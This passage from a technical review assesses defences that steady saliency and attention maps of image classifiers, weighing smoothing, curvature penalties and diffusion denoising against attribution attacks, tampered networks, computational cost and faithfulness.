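Recent certificates mostly protect something other than a gradient map. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) explains classifiers that take a vote over random groups of input features. Its guarantee covers an attacker who changes a limited number of features to change the predicted class. The attacker has to change the votes of many groups, and can only change a group's vote if the group contains a changed feature. A minimum number of the changed features must therefore appear among the most important ones in the explanation. This could help someone find the tampering, but an attribution attack leaves the class unchanged, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

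*FAME* (2026) looks for a small set of input features that is sufficient for the prediction. If those features keep their original values, no permitted change to the others can alter the class. The method proves this for the network itself rather than a smoothed copy, but it produces a set of features instead of a score for each pixel.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that certifying a model's prediction does not certify its map. They construct two models that are identical except that one puts extra weight on an input that is always zero in the test data. The models give identical predictions on that data, so they score the same on accuracy and every other check based on those predictions. Their gradients differ by the extra weight, and their predictions can also diverge once the input becomes active. Finding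 the difference beforehand requires access to the model's internals, such as its weights or gradients. The paper also argues that researchers almost never certify whether an explanation is faithful. Smoothing certificates don't fill that gap, because they cover only whether a map stays steady.

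## Do the defences work on large image models, and at what cost?

Certificates cover only tiny changes to a photograph, so evidence that either defence works on a large model has to come from attack tests at that scale. Wang and colleagues ran such tests on averaged maps from an ImageNet ResNet-50, but they trained networks with SSR only on CIFAR-10. Of the training methods compared earlier, only adversarial training has attack results on ImageNet.

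| Defence | Data | Network | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | Designed attack |
| Hessian-norm penalty | CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | Random noise |
| Low-curvature design | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | Random noise |
| Gradient penalty, high learning rate | Imagenette (10 classes, 224 by 224) | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 | Designed attack |
| Adversarial training | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Designed attack |
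| SmoothGrad, Uniform Gradient | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Designed attack |

Results on small images are weak evidence about large ones, because they don't always carry over even from one small dataset to another. The gradient penalty that steadied saliency maps on Imagenette made them less steady when Mehrpanah and colleagues used it to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The penalty raised sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.57, while a high learning rate lowered it to 0.24 and adversarial training to 0.18. On STL-10, a collection of 96-by-96-pixel photographs, few of them labelled, a high learning rate lowered the sensitivity of a small vision transformer only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.65.

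### Why SSR scales badly

SSR needs the matrix $W$, whose columns are the gradients of the logits. For a CIFAR-10 image, $W$ has 10 columns of 3,072 numbers and takes up 0.12 MB at 32-bit precision. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so $W$ for one photograph has 1,000 columns of 150,528 numbers and takes up 0.6 GB. A batch of 32 photographs would need 19 GB for $W$ alone.

Each column also takes one backward pass. A typical ImageNet training run goes through 1.28 million images about 90 times. At one backward pass per image, that is 115 million passes, and SSR would add another 115 billion.

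Updating the weights makes the memory problem worse. To reduce the penalty, the program has to differentiate it with respect to the weights, so it must keep the intermediate results of all 1,000 backward passes. The convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 output about 11 million numbers per image, or 44 MB. If each backward pass stores roughly that much, a single photograph needs 44 GB. The program could recompute these results instead of storing them, but that would take even longer. Finding the eigenvalue takes little memory, since SSR gets it from a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of only 4 MB.

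### Measuring curvature along a few directions

A program can find the largest eigenvalue without ever building $W$. It needs only the product of the approximate Hessian and a vector $v$:

$$\tilde{H}v = W\left(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)W^\top v$$

The last part, $W^\top v$, lists the slopes of the logits in direction $v$. One forward pass gives all 1,000 slopes if the program computes the derivative alongside the values. Multiplying by the middle matrix is quick, and multiplying by $W$ takes one backward pass from a weighted sum of the logits. The product therefore takes two passes, regardless of the number of classes.

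Power iteration repeats this multiplication, rescaling the result to length one each time, which turns $v$ towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. If the second-largest eigenvalue is half the largest, ten rounds shrink the error in direction about a thousandfold and take 20 passes instead of 1,000. The program can then hold that direction fixed and penalise the variance of the logits' slopes along it, so it only has to differentiate one directional derivative again. This gives the same weight update as penalising the exact eigenvalue, as long as the direction is accurate and no other eigenvalue ties for the largest.

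Sampling takes even less computation, with one backward pass per estimate. The program draws a label at random from the network's own probabilities and computes the loss gradient for that label. The gradient's squared length is on average the sum of the eigenvalues of $\tilde{H}$, which is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue. In the earlier two-class example, with $p = 0.9$ and logit gradients that differ by a length of 10, the squared length is 1 for the likely class and 81 for the unlikely one. The average is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 81 = 9$, which matches the eigenvalue. The estimate is noisy for a confident network because most of the average comes from a label that the program seldom draws. A penalty that always uses the correct label, like the one Mehrpanah and colleagues tested, would use only the squared length of 1 if the likely class is correct.

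The Hessian-norm penalty of Dombrowski and colleagues also uses a random direction, and the number of passes it needs doesn't depend on the number of classes or pixels. So curvature penalties don't all need the 1,000 logit gradients that SSR computes. But none of the tests in the table above trained an ImageNet network with a curvature penalty, and in May 2026 Mehrpanah and colleagues still listed ImageNet and pretrained transformers as future work for their approach.

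A high learning rate needs no extra passes, so it should be the easiest of the training methods to scale up. Mehrpanah and colleagues raised the rate from 0.005 to 0.5 for the ResNet-50 on Imagenette. A common recipe for training a ResNet on ImageNet starts at 0.1, so many existing networks may already have part of the benefit. If the ImageNet ResNet-50 in the 2020 tests was trained this way, the benefit was too small, because its saliency maps still changed a great deal under attack. The comparison is rough because those attacks had a far larger budget and the effect of a learning rate also depends on the batch size.

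### Fifty passes for one map

Averaging needs the gradient of only one logit for each noisy copy, so a 50-sample map takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes, however many classes there are. The noisy copies of a photograph take up 30 MB, and a program can process them together as a batch. A larger network makes each pass slower but doesn't change the number of passes. Averaging Integrated Gradients maps over 50 noisy copies, with 50 points on each path, takes 2,500 forward and 2,500 backward passes.

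Whether averaging or a training penalty adds more computation depends on how many maps people need. If a penalty made ImageNet training take four times as long, as the gradient penalty did on Imagenette, it would add the equivalent of about 346 million forward and backward passes. Averaging adds 49 passes per map, so it would add less computation than the penalty for up to about seven million maps.

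Testing an averaged map against attack takes far more computation than making one. An attack of 50 steps on a 50-sample map requires 2,500 gradients, and the attacker has to differentiate each of them again. For 1,000 photographs and four budgets, that comes to 10 million gradients for one type of attack. This probably helps explain why direct attacks on averaged maps have used few steps.

### Attention maps follow different rules

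Vision transformers offer another way to make a map. ViT-B/16 cuts a 224-by-224 photograph into 196 patches. In each attention layer, every patch has a query and a key, two lists of $q$ numbers, and the layer compares the queries with the keys to decide how much information each patch should take from the others:

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{q}}\right)$$

Softmax makes the weights in each row of $A$ add up to one. An attention map displays these weights as an explanation. It can show only the last layer or combine several, as attention rollout does by following the weights from layer to layer.

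Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the stability of such a map depends on its entropy, $-\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$, where $a_i$ is the weight on patch $i$. Entropy is highest when all patches have equal weight and zero when one patch has all the weight. The table shows cases with 196 patches, where one patch has a given weight and the others share the rest equally. The last column gives the Euclidean distance the map moves if an attacker shifts the peak to another patch.

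| Weight on one patch | Entropy | Distance the map moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (all equal) | 5.28 | 0 |
| 10% | 5.07 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 3.33 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.41 |

Their Proposition 2 generalises this pattern. The lower the entropy an attention layer can reach, the further an attacker could move its map. Training with a high learning rate enlarges the weights that produce the queries and keys, which makes softmax sharper and allows lower entropy. This training can therefore make attention maps less steady, even though it steadies gradient maps.

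The proposition gives only an upper bound, because it considers every map above the entropy limit and allows any change to the image. A sharply focused map could still be stable if no small change to the image moved the focus. The tests also report the average entropy of the layers, but the proposition concerns the lowest entropy an attacker can reach, which can differ from the average. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the average entropy of every softmax network was within 0.0001 of the maximum, yet the sensitivity of last-layer attention maps ranged from 0.00 to 0.99.

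To test whether softmax was responsible, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced it with kernelised attention, which applies a simple function such as GELU to each entry of the queries and keys and then multiplies them, without making the weights sum to one. The table shows some results on Imagenette, where the highest possible entropy is about 5.27. Lower sensitivity is better.

| Attention and training | Average entropy | Last-layer attention | Attention rollout | Attention combined with gradients |
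|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, baseline | 5.26 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Softmax, gradient penalty | 5.02 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Softmax, adversarial training | 5.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Softmax, high learning rate | 5.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Kernelised, baseline | 4.66 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Kernelised, high learning rate | 4.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.01 |

With softmax, the high learning rate and the gradient penalty both made rollout maps much less steady. With kernelised attention, the high learning rate made rollout and last-layer maps steadier, but it made maps that combine attention with gradients less steady. Those combined maps had a sensitivity of 1.01, which means that the attack turned them by about 61 degrees or more. Even with the high learning rate, the kernelised network's maps were less steady in all three columns than those of the softmax network with no defence.

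The softmax baseline is not clearly the best either, because its entropy of 5.26 means that its attention was spread almost evenly over the image. Such maps are steady partly because they single out very little. Raising the softmax temperature flattens the weights, so it has the same drawback. Mehrpanah and colleagues present kernelised attention as a way to test their explanation, not as a finished defence.

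The improvement also depended on GELU. Mehrpanah and colleagues tried ReLU, softplus, cosine similarity and a shifted exponential function, and none gave the same benefit. They don't yet know why functions as similar as GELU and softplus behave so differently. On STL-10, the high learning rate raised the kernelised network's rollout sensitivity from 0.12 to 0.61. A more basic obstacle for large models is that a pretrained transformer's weights don't fit the new attention layers, so the whole network has to be retrained.

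### Denoised Diffusion Smoothing

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, leave the transformer as it is and clean the image first. Their method, Denoised Diffusion Smoothing, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images back into clear ones. It works as follows:

1. The program adds Gaussian noise to the image, by default with a standard deviation of 8/255.
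2. It works out which stage of the diffusion process has that amount of noise, and rescales the image to match.
3. The diffusion model removes the noise, and with it, ideally, much of the attacker's perturbation.
4. The transformer processes the cleaned image, and the program computes the map.
5. The program repeats this with fresh noise and combines the results.

SmoothGrad gives the network noisy images of a kind it may never have seen in training. Denoising avoids this, and in Hu and colleagues' experiments it improved the map more than adding noise did. They deleted the pixels that the map ranked highest and measured how well the attacked network could still classify the images, so a lower score means a better map. The score was 38.1 with neither component, 21.4 with noise alone, 18.5 with denoising alone and 15.3 with both.

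They also prove that, with enough noise, the top-ranked patches and the prediction stay nearly the same as long as the image changes by less than some distance. This guarantee doesn't cover the attacks in their experiments, which can move a 224-by-224 photograph by a distance of 388 times the standard deviation of the default noise.

Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated some of the experiments and checked the proofs. They could not verify either of the two theorems they examined as originally stated. One fails in a borderline case, which a strict inequality fixes. The proof of the other relies on a condition that the original paper never defines. In their corrected version of the second theorem, the proof requires the noise to be above a certain level, but the printed theorem mistakenly requires it to be below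 that level.

The main experiment tested whether the map still highlights the object after an attack. Kurek and colleagues used a pretrained ViT-Base and 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. They made the maps with Transformer Attribution, which combines attention, gradients and relevance scores. In the table, pixel accuracy and overlap compare the highlighted area with the outline, and average precision makes the same comparison without a fixed cut-off.

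| Test | Pixel accuracy | Overlap | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, Kurek and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Attack, Hu and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Attack with denoising, Hu and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Attack, Kurek and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Attack with denoising, Kurek and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

Both teams found that denoising helps, and in the reproduction it recovered more than half of the loss caused by the attack on each measure. The absolute scores are harder to reconcile, because average precision under attack in the original results is higher than Kurek and colleagues measured without an attack. The original figures are also more regular than independent measurements would usually be. With two exceptions, both for DeiT on the COCO dataset, every segmentation score for DeiT, another vision transformer, is exactly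 0.01 above the score for ViT, and every score for a third model, Swin, is exactly 0.02 above it, on three different datasets.

Kurek and colleagues suspect the scores differ because the code did. Hu and colleagues told them the public code was out of date but did not supply the newer version. The reproduction is therefore the safer guide to the size of the effect, although it used only ImageNet and a single random seed.

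The benefit also depended on the type of map. With DeiT, denoising raised the pixel accuracy of Transformer Attribution from 0.68 to 0.79, but lowered that of last-layer attention from 0.66 to 0.60. Layer-wise relevance propagation stayed at 0.62. These results only partly support Hu and colleagues' description of their method as a plug-in that works with any way of making the map.

The test is also weaker than an adaptive attack on the attribution map would be. Kurek and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which in its standard form is designed to change the predicted class rather than the map. They applied it to the image before denoising, so the attack was not optimised against the diffusion model.

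### The price of denoising

Hu and colleagues call their method fast and report a time of 0.32 seconds per denoised copy. In the reproduction, processing all the photographs with Transformer Attribution took 56 minutes without denoising and just over 10 hours with it. Each photograph had two denoised copies, so the extra time comes to about 3.9 seconds per copy, 12 times the original figure.

One possible reason is that Hu and colleagues may have timed a shortcut that removes all the noise in one pass. They report 0.318 seconds for 8 denoising steps and 0.333 seconds for 193, but 193 steps would take about 24 times as long as 8 if every step required a pass through the diffusion model. Kurek and colleagues also used only half of an A100 graphics processor and denoised one image at a time, which slowed the work down.

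Energy use for ViT rose by a factor of 5 to 21, depending on the attribution method. For Attribution Rollout, the best-performing method in the reproduction, estimated emissions rose from 44 to 546 grams of carbon dioxide for the whole set of photographs. That is little per map, but each map used only two copies. Hu and colleagues give 100,000 repetitions as an example, which would take nearly nine hours per photograph at their own speed and four and a half days at the speed of the reproduction. Kurek and colleagues suggest using smaller denoising models and fewer steps, but did not test either.

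### Models without a fixed list of classes

Many large image models today are not classifiers, including CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images without labels. The experiments described above used neither. ViT-Base, the transformer in the reproduction, has about 86 million weights, while the largest image models have billions.

Averaging should carry over to CLIP and DINO with little change, because it only needs the gradient of a single number. For CLIP, that number could be the similarity between the image and a caption. SSR is harder to adapt because its formula uses class probabilities. A CLIP user can get probabilities by comparing an image with a list of captions, but the penalty would then depend on the captions chosen. DINO gives no class probabilities unless someone adds a classifier. Denoising works on the image alone, so it could be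 applied before either model, if the diffusion model was trained on similar images.

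## What do smoother maps fail to protect or reveal?

The attack tests described so far assume that the attacker adds a small amount to each pixel value and that nobody has tampered with the network. Someone who breaks either assumption may still produce a misleading map, even after smoothing. Attack tests also can't show whether a steadier map still describes the network accurately.

### Attacks that move pixels or change colours

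Smoothed maps held up better than plain ones when Dombrowski and colleagues attacked them directly. The attack on SmoothGrad was a fairer test than the attack on softplus-smoothed maps, because it ran for as many steps as the attack on the plain saliency map and used steps three times as large.

The attack may still have been weak. The SmoothGrad maps averaged only 10 noisy copies, so the typical sampling error could be as large as 32 per cent of the longest gradient. An attacker who used more copies at each step would get a more accurate direction. The results are also relative. A manipulated map that matches its target less closely could still fool a reader, and the similarity scores don't show when it would stop.

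Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) tried a wider range of attacks in *On Smoothed Explanations*. They found that smoothed maps resist mainly additive attacks, which add a perturbation to the pixel values. Attackers could still manipulate the maps by combining additive attacks with non-additive ones, which alter the image in other ways, such as moving its pixels slightly or changing all its colours by the same rule.

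A change of this kind can be hard to see even when the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images is large. Suppose neighbouring pixel values in a 224-by-224 colour photograph typically differ by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting the photograph sideways by one pixel then changes it by a distance of about 19, compared with about 12 for changing every value by 8/255. SmoothGrad's noise changes each value independently, so its noisy copies almost never resemble a shifted photograph.

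When an image is shifted, its attribution map should shift with it, so a fair test would shift the map back before comparing it with the original map. Otherwise, a pixel-by-pixel measure would count a correct change as damage.

A defender could respond by averaging over small shifts and colour changes as well as noise. That would require more copies of the image, and it would protect only against the kinds of change the defender had thought of.

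### Networks trained to mislead

Averaging works because the gradient's fluctuations differ between noisy copies of the image and partly cancel. If someone has altered the network so that its gradient is misleading in the same way at every copy, averaging won't remove the error.

A simple way for the tamperer to do this is to add the same term, $a \cdot x$, to every logit, where $a$ is a fixed vector with large values in one corner of the image. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so every probability stays the same for every image. But the gradient of each logit gains the vector $a$, and so does the SmoothGrad map, because averaging leaves a constant unchanged.

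The tampered network would even do better in a robustness test. Suppose the honest gradient has length 1 and $a$ has length 10, at right angles to it. An attack that turns the honest part by 90 degrees turns the whole map by only about 8 degrees. The extra term is linear, so it adds no curvature. Computing the map from the log-probability would defeat this trick because the term cancels, but someone who can retrain the network could target that map too.

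In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) tested networks retrained following a method by Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), which adds a term to the training loss that pushes the gradient towards an arbitrary patch of pixels in the top left corner. This term is a training penalty like those used for defence, but with a different goal. The tampered networks classified as accurately as ordinary ones.

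The networks were ResNet-18s, and for two of the datasets it was known which parts of the image an attribution map should highlight. In Hard MNIST, each image has one large digit on a coloured background, with smaller digits and patches of noise as distractions. In the chest X-ray set, Bhalla and colleagues added a barely visible patch of noise to every normal scan. The network relied on this patch completely. When they put the patches on the pneumonia scans instead, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero.

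Each map's score measures its overlap with the correct pixels. If the digit or patch covers $n$ pixels, the score is the number of those pixels that are also in the map's top $n$, divided by the number of pixels in at least one of the two sets. FullGrad maps also count the contribution of the network's constants.

| Map | Hard MNIST, ordinary network | Hard MNIST, tampered | X-ray, ordinary network | X-ray, tampered |
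|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.117 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.158 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.004 |
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.821 | 0.631 |

Tampering lowered SmoothGrad's score on Hard MNIST from 0.252 to 0.158, which means it found roughly 27 per cent of the digit's pixels instead of 40. The scores suggest less damage than Bhalla and colleagues' description of the tampered SmoothGrad maps as entirely uninterpretable. SmoothGrad on the tampered network still scored higher than the saliency map on the ordinary one. It also scored well above SHAP, another attribution method, which scored 0.036 and, according to Bhalla and colleagues, performed about as well as random scores.

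SmoothGrad probably kept some of its accuracy because the extra loss term acts on the gradient at the training images, while SmoothGrad averages gradients at noisy copies. A tamperer who expected SmoothGrad could apply the same term to noisy copies during training, so the experiment probably understates what a determined tamperer could do.

We can learn little about tampering from the X-ray result, because SmoothGrad had already missed the patch on the ordinary network. That is a serious failure in itself, since the patch was the only thing the network used. Averaging doesn't seem to be the cause, because the plain saliency map did even worse.

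In fairness, smoothing was never meant to stop tampering with the network, since researchers usually define an attribution attack as one that leaves the network unchanged. Bhalla and colleagues offer a separate remedy, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), shown in the last row of the table. DiET alternates between two steps. The first searches for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the output nearly the same when a plain colour replaces all the others. The second retrains the network to give the same output whether or not the other pixels are replaced, while staying close to the original network's predictions.

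DiET's scores held up much better, and its networks agreed with the tampered ones on 97 to 100 per cent of images. But DiET requires the full network and its training data, and its map explains a new network rather than the tampered one. The two networks may use different pixels even when their predictions agree.

### Should a jagged network have a jagged map?

If a network's gradient changes sharply between two similar images, an accurate saliency map must change sharply too. A smoother map would hide a real property of the network, an objection that Yeh and colleagues raise themselves.

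To answer it, they measure faithfulness by how well a map predicts the effect of changing the image. Let $\Delta$ be a random change, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the map. The infidelity is

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_\Delta\Big[\big(\Delta \cdot \Phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - \Delta))\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is the change in output that the map predicts when the tester subtracts $\Delta$ from the image, and the bracket after it is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared error of the prediction, so lower is better.

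Yeh and colleagues illustrate the idea with a function of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, that works like a staircase. With $a$ fixed at 20, the output stays flat as $b$ rises by one unit, climbs by 1 over the next unit, then repeats this pattern. At $b = 11.9$ the saliency map is (1, 0), so $b$ appears not to matter. Averaging the map over a very wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5).

| Increase in b from 11.9 | Actual change in output | Predicted by saliency map | Predicted by averaged map |
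|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The saliency map predicts the effect of the tiny change exactly but is completely wrong about the large one. At $b = 12.1$ it flips to (0, 1) and predicts that raising $b$ by 4 would raise the output by 4, but the true increase is again 2. The function responds to a large change in the same way at both points, yet the map is completely different, so it can't be right at both. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that if a map varies much more than the output does around an image, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby.

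So the case for a jagged map depends on the size of the changes the map is supposed to describe. The formula for the map with the lowest possible infidelity makes this precise:

$$\Phi^*(x) = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]\big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\,(f(x) - f(x - \Delta))\big]$$

If each change affects one pixel by a vanishingly small amount, the best map is the saliency map. If the changes are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula reduces to the gradient-free form of SmoothGrad with the same $\sigma$. Each map is therefore the most faithful one possible for its own kind of change, so the choice of changes largely determines which map is rated most faithful.

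Smoothing is better suited to questions about large changes, such as what would happen if part of a tumour were missing from a scan. Working out how an attacker could exploit the network requires the unsmoothed gradient.

### When averaging improves both scores

Yeh and colleagues also prove that averaging can lower infidelity, under conditions on two constants. The theorem depends on how large the errors are when the map of a nearby image $z$ is used to predict the effect of changes to an image $x$, and on how far those errors cancel.

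- $C_1$ compares how differently the network responds to the same change at $z$ and at $x$ with the size of the borrowed maps' errors. It is small when the network's responses are much steadier than its maps.
- $C_2$ is the squared average error divided by the average squared error. It is 1 if every neighbour makes the same error, and close to 0 if the errors cancel.

The infidelity of the averaged map $\Phi_k$ then satisfies

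$$\text{INFD}(\Phi_k, f, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\text{INFD}(\Phi, f, z)\big]$$

The theorem's stated condition is $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, but its bound on the squared error is positive only when $C_1$ is below 0.25. At $C_1 = 0.5$ the bound is negative, which a squared error cannot be. The proof drops a positive term. Keeping that term changes the denominator to $(1 - \sqrt{C_1})^2$, and the bound then holds for every $C_1$ below 1. Averaging is certain to help when $\sqrt{C_1} + \sqrt{C_2}$ is at most 1. With $C_1 = 0.04$, for example, $C_2$ can be as high as 0.64.

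Even the corrected theorem compares the averaged map with the typical map of a neighbouring image instead of the map at $x$, though Yeh and colleagues expect the two to be close. Its constants must also hold for the worst input, and the experiments don't measure them, so the case for smoothing in practice depends on the results below.

Yeh and colleagues scored 50 images per dataset. Their averaged maps, which they call SmoothGrad, used 200 copies with uniform noise of up to 0.2 per pixel, so they correspond to Uniform Gradient in this report. They measured sensitivity as the largest change in the map at 50 random points within 0.1 per pixel. The table shows saliency maps multiplied by pixel values. They measured infidelity by removing square patches of the image, and the last column gives the score of a map optimised for exactly those removals.

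| Dataset | Sensitivity, plain | Sensitivity, averaged | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, averaged | Infidelity, optimised map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 | 2.27 |
| ImageNet | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Averaging worsened neither score in Yeh and colleagues' tests. They write that it improved both for every method and dataset, which is slightly too strong because sensitivity on CIFAR-10 didn't change. On ImageNet, averaging halved the sensitivity but barely changed the infidelity. The best evidence that averaging makes maps more faithful comes from small images, because the ImageNet results mainly show that it didn't make them less faithful.

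The results for the optimised map complicate the claim that faithfulness and steadiness need not trade off. It was the most faithful map on both MNIST and ImageNet, but it was the steadiest on MNIST, with a sensitivity of 0.24, and the least steady on ImageNet, at 1.33.

The amount of noise also matters. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, infidelity first fell and then gradually rose, while sensitivity kept falling. Someone who tuned the radius only for low sensitivity would pick the largest value, well past the point where the map was most faithful. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a radius of 2 can move a pixel by twice its whole range. Measuring infidelity at several radii would show where to stop, provided the tester chose the image changes used to measure it beforehand.

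### Can people read the smoother map?

A lower infidelity score doesn't guarantee that a person learns more from the map. Yeh and colleagues trained two networks on images that had a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied only on the picture and the other only on the caption. Sixteen people saw maps for both networks and had to decide which half each network used.

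| Map | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Map optimised for this test | 0.00 | 88% |

With two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time. People gave 32 answers for each method, and the saliency map and SmoothGrad differed by only one correct answer. Averaging cut the infidelity by almost a third, but people's answers were still about as accurate as guessing. The optimised map did far better, but it had an advantage because the changes used to build it removed exactly one half of the image or the other.

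Another test in the same paper replaced the weights of a ResNet-50's final layer with random ones, which should change a faithful map a great deal. Averaging helped for signed maps, where it lowered the rank correlation between the old and new maps from 0.17 to 0.10. But it raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.62 when the maps used absolute values, as many heatmaps do. This small increase suggests that the averaged heatmap depended slightly more on the image and less on what the network had learned.

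*SAM* (2020) shows that making SmoothGrad smoother can bring an ordinary ResNet's map closer to the map a more robust ResNet gives for a different prediction. A reader who saw only the smooth map could then have trouble telling which network or prediction it explained.

Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that blending a network with a kernel, a weighting over nearby inputs, gives strictly more robust explanations when the network isn't robust. They argue that explanations of any model may become less faithful as they become more robust. This is compatible with the MNIST curve, where moderate averaging improved both scores and heavier averaging improved one at the expense of the other. Ajalloeian and colleagues also report mixed results, with smoothed maps better than plain gradients in some settings and worse in others.

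More recent research, including the 2025 paper on complexity and faithfulness mentioned earlier, still treats this as a trade-off. The program already computes the logits of every noisy copy, so it can count how many copies still get the original class without running the network again. A low count is one sign of a large gap between the network and the smoothed version that the map describes. If most copies get a different class, the map mainly describes how the network behaves on images it classifies differently from the original.

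### Changing the network instead of the map

A training penalty avoids this gap, because the saliency map is still the exact gradient of the network that makes the predictions. Yeh and colleagues show that low curvature also helps a plain gradient predict larger changes. If the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian stays below $L$ in absolute value throughout the region the changes cover, the saliency map's infidelity is at most

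$$\frac{L^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta\|^4$$

Halving $L$ cuts this limit on infidelity to a quarter and, as in the earlier curvature bounds, halves the limit on how far an attack can move the map. A perfectly linear network has no curvature, so its gradient predicts every change in its output exactly. But for large changes to a photograph, the fourth power makes the infidelity limit too loose to be useful unless the curvature is extremely low.

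On MNIST digits, the saliency map's infidelity was 2.42 for an ordinary network and 0.36 for an adversarially trained one. Averaging the maps lowered the ordinary network's score only to 1.88 and barely changed the adversarially trained network's score, from 0.36 to 0.35.

Much of that improvement may come from the network's output changing less, because infidelity is an absolute error. If every change in output were 2.6 times smaller, infidelity would improve by about the same amount as it did, even if the map were no better relative to the output. The scores for Integrated Gradients, SHAP and the optimised map also fell by factors of 7 to 9, which fits this explanation. Dividing infidelity by the average squared change in output would make the two networks comparable.

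Other evidence also suggests that robust networks need less smoothing. In *SAM*, random noise changed the gradients of robust classifiers far less than those of ordinary ones, and the average rank correlation was about 36 times higher. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the ordinary classifiers' average must have been below 0.03. Tan and Tian likewise conclude that a robust model gives robust explanations without extra measures.

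That depends on what counts as a robust model. If a robust model is only one whose output changes slowly, the conclusion fails for saliency maps, as the earlier two-pixel network shows.

A training penalty also changes the network that the map describes. If a hospital replaces its old classifier with a retrained one, the new map correctly describes the new classifier. But if the old classifier made last year's diagnoses, or belongs to someone who won't retrain it, a steady map of a retrained copy can't show what the old one relied on. Averaging at least starts from the original network's gradients.
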